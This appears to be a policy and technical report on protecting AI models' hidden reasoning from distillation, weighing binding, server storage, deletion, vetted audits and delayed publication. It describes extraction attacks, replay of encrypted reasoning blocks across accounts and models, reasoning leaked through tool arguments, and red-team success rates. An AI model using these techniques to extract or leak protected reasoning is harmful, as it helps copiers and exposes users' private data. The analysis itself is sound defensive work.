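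### Would copiers still need to cheat?

Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, so Chinese companies would still have to disguise themselves to open accounts with it, even if nobody had to trick a model into revealing its reasoning.

Competitors would have plenty of help from the gray market described in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Its sellers offer Chinese students, professors, programmers and companies access to American models at prices as much as 70% to 90% below the official ones. They register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. They also earn money by selling their customers' conversations to AI developers.

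At present, those conversations contain answers, summaries and encrypted blocks that binding makes useless to a buyer. If reasoning were published, each conversation would include a full trace. A company could then buy traces of real work in bulk without sending the provider any requests, so the provider would have no account to close. This may be the largest practical change for companies like SenseTime, which buy their data from others.

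### Trade secrets and contracts

Publication would also weaken a provider's position in court. Under American federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A trace that any customer can read, save and post online would probably fail both tests. The provider would keep its rights in anything it had not revealed, such as the model's parameters and training methods.

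It is uncertain how much trade secret protection providers have to lose. Toner says distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets improperly if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets at all. A defendant could also dispute whether the providers took reasonable measures to protect their secrets, since Matthew Green warned OpenAI and Anthropic about replay in spring 2026 and neither acted on the warning at the time.

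A provider could try to keep trade-secret protection by showing traces only to customers who promise confidentiality, as companies do with other sensitive documents. Laws against unauthorized access don't depend on secrecy in the same way. According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies more directly than trade-secret law to copiers who use false credentials. That would still be true if the reasoning were readable.

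A contract can forbid training on text that everyone can see. The terms for Claude and GPT generally prohibit customers from using them to build competing models, and publishing the reasoning would not change that. But Lambert writes that this rule has gone largely unenforced. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knows of only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts.

Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them, and someone who downloads a stranger's log usually hasn't agreed to anything. Even when a contract does apply, a judgment from an American court is hard to enforce against a company in China. The terms would mostly restrain American and European developers that have lawyers and assets to lose, so published reasoning would help rivals who ignore the terms more than those who follow them.

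### Companies that publish everything and still compete

DeepSeek and Moonshot give away their models as well as their reasoning, and other developers train on what they release. Yet both companies remain important competitors. According to TechInformed, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all had models in the top 15 on the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis in February 2026. Five months later, K3 unsettled financial markets.

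Anthropic and Google also showed their models' reasoning for part of 2025 and were still among the leaders afterwards. But both stopped within months, so their experience doesn't show what permanent publication would do.

These examples show that a company can survive without hiding its models' reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about a company that is ahead. An open-weight developer that trails the leaders by a few months attracts users through low prices and the freedom to run the model themselves, so it loses little when others copy its work. OpenAI and Anthropic charge more because their models can do things that others can't. Just Security argues that they need this income to recover the billions they spend on computing, and they have less time to earn it if copies arrive sooner.

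Most open-weight developers publish their models' reasoning and parameters but keep the training data private. Lambert describes Nemotron as one of the few models whose developer has released the data used in the later stages of training.

### What the United States has done

The American government has so far responded to distillation mostly with warnings. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorized copying of American models by foreign adversaries. In September, Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) still described lawmakers as considering such measures.

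The day after the committee vote, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he acknowledged that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals but said that foreign companies could sell them for less. The government promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop defenses and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. Uren mocked the last promise because it commits the government only to exploring action.

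Concern about wider relations with China has impeded stronger steps. In June, the administration held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. In their advisory of 8 September, the security agencies named six companies and said they were probably acting with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had still put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

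Moonshot and Zhipu now worry about a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licenses for overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The rule limits what a company can do with copied reasoning, whether it extracts the text, buys it or reads it in a published trace.

Just Security calls for the government to go further and impose first trade restrictions and then sanctions on the copiers. Toner warned the Senate that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if they made American products harder to use or drew attention away from hacking and the theft of whole models. She would rather make it legally safer for AI companies to share information about attacks.

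Publication would be hard to reconcile with either approach. The security agencies advise American developers to alter their models' responses when they suspect copying, which makes sense only if the developers have something to withhold. A provider that gave its models' reasoning to every customer could still ask the government to act against fake accounts and stolen credit cards, but it would find it harder to argue that the reasoning itself was a national asset.

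## What options lie between full secrecy and full publication?

A provider that wants to keep its models' reasoning from rivals has alternatives to the encrypted blocks used in July 2026. It can tie each block to the conversation it came from, keep the reasoning on its own servers, or delete the reasoning once the model has answered. It can also show the full text to a few people it trusts, or publish it once it is too old to help a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly chosen to tie the blocks more tightly to their conversations and to add filters.

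### Tying a block to its account and conversation

To prevent replay, Panfilov and colleagues propose first tying each block to an account. The server would include the user's identifier in the data that the authentication code covers, and reject the block if a different account sends it. It wouldn't have to store anything to do this.

Customers could still move their own blocks between conversations, which is all a copier needs. Panfilov and colleagues therefore chain a conversation's blocks together with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Let rₙ be the reasoning in block n, u the user's identifier and s the conversation's identifier. In slightly different notation from theirs, the value that the server attaches to the next block is

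bₙ₊₁ = H(u ‖ s ‖ H(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins texts end to end. The two salts are extra values that make it harder to guess the reasoning by hashing likely texts. The server hashes the previous block's reasoning, joins the result to the two identifiers, and hashes everything again.

Suppose the agent repairing the shop's payment page identifies the settings file as a possible cause in block 1, rules it out in block 2 and finds the bug elsewhere in block 3. Block 3 includes a value computed from block 2 and the conversation's identifier. If someone copies block 3 alone into a new conversation, the identifier is different and block 2 is missing, so the server calculates a different value and rejects the block.

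Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the chain doesn't stop someone who replays an entire conversation in its original order. The chain makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs the whole session rather than one block. The formula also leaves out the visible messages, so by itself it would let a customer keep the reasoning and rewrite the requests around it. Elsewhere, they suggest hashing the prompt and the conversation history too.

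They would also like the server to refuse any block it has accepted before. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations, because many programs send the whole history with every request, and the block from the first answer arrives again at every later turn. The server would also need to record every block it had seen, although the reason for giving the blocks to the client was to avoid keeping such records.

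Using a single key for all customers also raises the risk of repeating a nonce, a number the server uses when it encrypts a block. A nonce must never repeat under the same key, because a repeat can help an attacker compare two texts or forge a new one. Green remarked in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks were probably a bit too short. Panfilov and colleagues advise providers to choose nonces at random and check that each is new. Giving each account its own key would also reduce the risk, since far fewer blocks would share a key, and would tie the blocks to accounts.

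### Branches, shortened histories and cheaper models

Strict binding interferes with things developers do for good reasons. For example, a developer may go back to the fifth turn of a conversation and try a second approach, so the first five blocks have to be valid in both versions. Panfilov and colleagues would let the new branch inherit the chain up to the split and then continue separately.

Shortening a conversation is harder. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so programs replace the early turns of a long session with a summary. If a summary replaces blocks 1 to 20, block 21 depends on a block that no longer exists, and a server that required an unbroken chain would have to recalculate every value after the gap.

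Panfilov and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee, that the surviving blocks are still in their original order. They suggest a Merkle tree, in which each value is a hash of the values below it, so the top value represents the whole session. The provider stores the top value, or a few from lower down, and uses them to check any surviving stretch of blocks. These values are tiny, but storing them means the scheme is no longer completely stateless.

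Convenience and security conflict when a customer switches models partway through a task. They may want an expensive model to plan the task and a cheap one to finish it, and the cheap model works best if it can read the plan. The July attacks relied on one model being allowed to read what another had written. The chained design of Panfilov and colleagues allows such downgrades, but their paper also makes the incompatible recommendation that servers reject any block not written by the model receiving it.

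Anthropic already had a partial answer in July, when no other Claude model in the tests could read Claude Fable 5's reasoning blocks. Its current documentation describes a mostly one-way arrangement. Fable 5 can read Claude Opus 5's reasoning, and Opus 5 can read that of the older Opus 4.8, but neither works in reverse. A customer who moves up to a stronger model therefore keeps the earlier reasoning, but a copier can't pass the stronger model's blocks to a weaker one.

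The restriction doesn't apply within the older generation. Haiku 4.5, the model that Panfilov and colleagues used to read other Claude models' blocks, still accepts blocks from Opus 4.8. The attack they reported no longer works, so Anthropic must be protecting that pair in some other way, such as filters or refusals.

### Old blocks and old keys

Binding protects only new blocks, since older ones contain no record of their user or conversation for the server to check. Retiring the old keys, as Panfilov and colleagues recommend, would also prevent the customers who own those blocks from using them.

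To limit disruption to businesses with paused projects, one proposal is for providers to accept both the old blocks and the new, bound ones for a fixed period. During that time, customers could submit their archives and receive bound blocks if they could show that the original sessions were theirs.

That proof may be hard to give because an old block doesn't identify its owner, and a provider that kept no records for a customer, as in a zero-data-retention arrangement, can't look up the session. Strangers could also keep misusing published blocks until the period ended, so a provider would have to weigh the benefit of a longer period to honest customers against the extra time for misuse.

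### What OpenAI has deployed

OpenAI described its defenses in November 2026, two months after disclosing the campaign it attributed to people working for Moonshot. For GPT-6.2, it ties reasoning to the conversation history, including the visible messages. If a user or agent edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after it, according to O'Shei. OpenAI also prevents its older, less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning.

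Several filters work on individual requests. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains its models on past successful attacks so that they refuse attempts to extract their reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checks the input for such attempts. Another checks the output for leaked reasoning, including the values that a model passes to tools. If those values weren't checked, a model could keep its reasoning out of the answer but write it into a search query or a file name.

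OpenAI also looks for connections between accounts and closes whole networks at once. The number of closures rose sharply in the summer of 2026. New usage policies, in force since 20 November, explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. They also require companies to get approval before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A reseller that forges identity documents is unlikely to apply for approval, but the rule gives OpenAI a simple reason to cut off its access.

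### How much does OpenAI's test show?

In OpenAI's internal test, six kinds of AI model played the attacker. They had the same information as an outside user and changed their approach according to how the target responded. The average success rates were:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, defenses at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
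| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Attacks on earlier reasoning became 270 times less successful, and attacks on current reasoning about 25 times less. Binding may explain some of this difference. It can stop a customer from putting old reasoning into an altered conversation, but someone who asks for the reasoning behind the current answer doesn't need to move or edit anything.

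The two columns differ in both the model and the defenses, so the test can't show which change helped more. An average can also hide one effective kind of attacker. If all six kinds made the same number of attempts and only one succeeded, its success rate would be 1.2% against earlier reasoning and 5.4% against current reasoning.

The test did not include human attackers or anyone with inside access. The figures also don't cover copiers who rebuild the reasoning from summaries and answers, as Javaheri and colleagues did, and a success rate of 0.2% would not have stopped them.

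OpenAI's account also gives no rate for legitimate requests blocked by mistake, as 日本時事新聞 notes. A provider could stop almost all theft by refusing every question about how a model reached its answer, so the defenses' success rate means little without the rate of mistaken blocks.

Developers can also lose the model's reasoning when they edit a conversation's history. Suppose an agent runs the shop's tests and gets 20,000 lines of output. Once the agent has read them, the developer's program deletes all but the last 50. That saves money on later requests, but it changes the history, so GPT-6.2 loses all the reasoning that followed the output. The model may have to work things out again, which takes longer and costs more, and its answers may get worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations, which preserves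 the reasoning that comes afterwards.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic announced similar filters on 12 October. According to 日本時事新聞, it said the amount of reasoning people extracted on its own platform had fallen by between 90% and more than 99%. Unlike OpenAI, it also gave an error rate, saying it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A customer whose agents make a million legitimate requests a month could still have up to 1,000 of them blocked, and would have to pay for those too.

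Those figures cover Anthropic's own platform, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude. One of these cloud services was still vulnerable to replay when Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments, although Google had already stopped the attack on its own Gemini models.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic binds its newest models' blocks to the conversation so far. If the history has changed, the developer can have the server either reject the request or drop the affected blocks and continue. The response lists any dropped blocks, so the developer can see why the model seems to be missing earlier information.

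Switching models during a conversation is less disruptive than editing the conversation's history. If a developer moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the server leaves out Fable's reasoning, and Opus works without it. When the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, Fable can read its old reasoning again if the developer's program has kept the reasoning blocks. A company can therefore still send difficult steps to one model and easy steps to another, although the cheaper model may repeat work.

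Binding blocks to accounts leaves gaps. Anthropic does not do this for Opus 5.5. For that model and several others, the server may ignore a block from an account no longer in good standing, so Anthropic can disable a known copier's blocks without changing any keys. Also, an "account" on Anthropic's own API is a whole organization, so if an employee shares a log with a colleague in another department, the colleague can use the reasoning in it, including any private data.

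### Keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers

If the provider stored every trace and gave the developer only a random identifier, public logs would contain no reasoning to decrypt. But identifiers can appear in public logs too, and a server that accepted one from any account would repeat the mistake of July 2026. The server can easily prevent this by checking who owns the trace, but the account's owner could still try to get the model to repeat the reasoning it had read. Panfilov and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they call this a robust solution and say it would rule out replay and extraction altogether.

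The storage itself probably costs little. At roughly four characters per token, a trace of 12,000 tokens takes up about 48 kilobytes, and a billion of them would fit on a few large hard disks. Panfilov and colleagues also expect a much more complicated API. The provider has to find the right trace within moments, keep it available if a machine fails and decide when to delete it. Developers can no longer keep a complete conversation themselves, or resume one after the provider has deleted its part.

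Anthropic has introduced brief storage of whole conversations for a different purpose. Its *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026) describes a feature that lets a program send a conversation once and then send only what is new. EconoTimes' *Claude Message Threads Beta Cuts Repeat Uploads After Setup* (2026) reports that a thread expires after five minutes without activity. A developer who takes a longer break presumably has to send the history again, so they still need their own copy.

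Server storage removes one privacy risk but adds another. A careless user can no longer publish a password hidden in a block, but the provider holds a large collection of customers' reasoning, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. A single break-in at the provider could expose the whole collection, whereas when clients keep the blocks, a thief needs both the provider's key and the blocks, which are scattered across many customers' computers. Customers with zero-data-retention arrangements have asked the provider not to hold their conversations, so it would have to offer them something else.

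### Deleting the reasoning after each turn

The provider could also let the model reason before each output and then delete the reasoning without storing or returning it, as Panfilov and colleagues suggest. They say several providers support this, and give a setting in Alibaba's Qwen models as an example.

Deleting the reasoning is the best option for keeping it private. An attacker can't recover a password from a deleted trace, or plant an instruction in earlier reasoning if the server doesn't accept any earlier reasoning. Attackers can still hide an instruction in the visible conversation. Customers can also still try to extract the reasoning behind the current answer, because the model needs it until it finishes writing.

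How much deleting the reasoning hurts the model's performance depends on when the provider does it. In a simple conversation, the next question may have little to do with the old reasoning, and the visible answer contains most of what matters. Deletion is more harmful for an agent that stops every few seconds to use a tool. If the provider deleted the reasoning at each stop, the agent repairing the payment page would see that it had opened the settings file but not why it had ruled that file out, and it might investigate the file again. The provider could avoid this by keeping the reasoning until the agent finishes its task, but a task can last for hours, and the text has to be stored somewhere until then.

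The provider would also lose evidence. It could scan each trace for misbehavior before deleting it, but if a customer reported weeks later that an agent had done something strange, neither the provider nor the customer could go back to the reasoning.

### Showing full traces to vetted readers

Anthropic has apparently given some customers Claude's full reasoning under the enterprise agreements that McCanna mentioned. He doesn't say what these agreements cost or who qualified, and it is unclear whether new customers can still get one.

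Giving traces to vetted customers would help companies that need a record of why an agent acted. McCanna warned developers to understand the restrictions before promising anyone an audit trail. A bank or hospital is less likely to copy a model than an anonymous account is, because it has a known identity and assets that a court can reach. But vetting can fail. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of operating through a shell company, and even an honest customer may post its logs online or lose them to a hacker.

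Outside auditors need broader access than customers, who want to read the traces of their own sessions. An auditor looking for deception or bias needs traces from many kinds of task, and those from real users contain private information. The provider could ask users for permission to share their traces or let the auditor supply test questions, although a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

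Limiting the number of reasoning traces shared would do more to prevent competitors from training on them than to prevent people from learning by reading them. *s1* improved a model with 1,000 traces, so a provider might let each auditor see a few hundred. That is probably too few to train a strong competitor but enough for an experienced engineer to pick up some of the provider's methods. The provider would therefore also have to check where the auditor's staff had worked and where they might go next.

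The independence of such audits would depend on their terms. Auditors may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding if the provider chooses them and can end their access. If the agreement also forbids them to quote a trace, the public can't check their findings. A contract could address both problems by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and allowing short quotations with private data removed.

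Panfilov and colleagues propose a more modest form of openness that needs no vetting. Providers could at least tell users when personal information enters the hidden reasoning and explain how the encryption protects it. A developer warned that block 12 contained a password, for example, could delete that block before publishing the log. This would help careful users protect their own data, but it wouldn't let them check how the model had reasoned.

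### Publishing the reasoning of older models

A provider could also wait until a model is no longer at the frontier and then publish its reasoning, as Panfilov and colleagues suggest. Because Anthropic changed its policy between models, its older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had readable reasoning for a time in 2025 while its newer models did not. This was not delayed publication, since Anthropic had not previously hidden the older model's reasoning.

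A provider could sensibly publish an old closed model's reasoning traces once an open-weight model with readable reasoning is as good, because copiers could then train on the open model's traces for free. Open models are about seven months behind, so a delay of about a year would leave some margin. The provider could check by training one student model on its old traces and another on traces from the best open model. If the two did equally well, including on long security and programming tasks, publishing the old traces would give copiers little extra help.

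A provider may use the same training methods for several generations of models, and an engineer could recognize those methods in an old trace. Releasing old traces might therefore harm a provider more by exposing trade secrets than by giving competitors training data.

Before publishing an older model's reasoning, the provider would have to make sure the model couldn't read newer models' blocks. Otherwise a copier could give the older model a block from the latest one and look for the block's contents in the older model's readable reasoning. Anthropic's one-way arrangement already prevents this for most combinations. The provider should also publish only new traces and keep the old keys secret, because releasing a key would expose every old block it protects, including those with customers' passwords.

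The delay is the main drawback for outside oversight. Researchers could study how a family of models tends to deceive or make mistakes, and later models may share those tendencies. But they couldn't catch a fault that first appeared in the current model, which most customers would be using. Providers also withdraw old models, so researchers would need one to remain available after it was no longer sold.

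### How do the options compare?

A provider could combine these options, because binding, server storage and deletion determine where the reasoning is kept, while vetted access and delayed release determine who may read it. For example, it could bind the blocks of its current models, show some traces to auditors and publish the traces of models more than a year old. The table assumes that current models also have filters like those OpenAI and Anthropic now use.

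| Option | Theft of reasoning | User privacy | Planted instructions | Outside oversight | Value to copiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted and bound blocks | Hard, but customers can still try to extract their own traces | Strangers can't use the blocks; users can't inspect them | Blocked between unlinked accounts | None | Answers and summaries |
| Storage on the provider's servers | Similar to bound blocks | No reasoning in shared logs, but the provider holds it all | Blocked if the server checks who owns each trace | None | Answers and summaries |
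| Deletion after each turn | Only current reasoning is exposed | Best, since no trace remains | Blocked in earlier reasoning, still possible in visible text | None, and no record for later investigations | Answers and summaries |
| Full traces for vetted readers | Depends on the readers' honesty and security | Good if auditors use test questions, worse with real sessions | Readers may notice them | Good, but by people the provider chooses | Low if the provider limits the number of traces |
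| Release for older models | Nothing left to steal from those models | Worse for users who don't check their logs | Visible, though the text still needs signing and binding | Broad but late | Low once open models have caught up |

All of these options still give a copier answers and summaries from which to rebuild reasoning. A provider could withhold the summaries too, but honest users would then know even less about what the model was doing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defenses that work on batches of traces might do better than those that protect one trace at a time. OpenAI's searches for networks of accounts rely on a similar idea, since a copier who never asks for hidden reasoning still has to ask thousands of questions.
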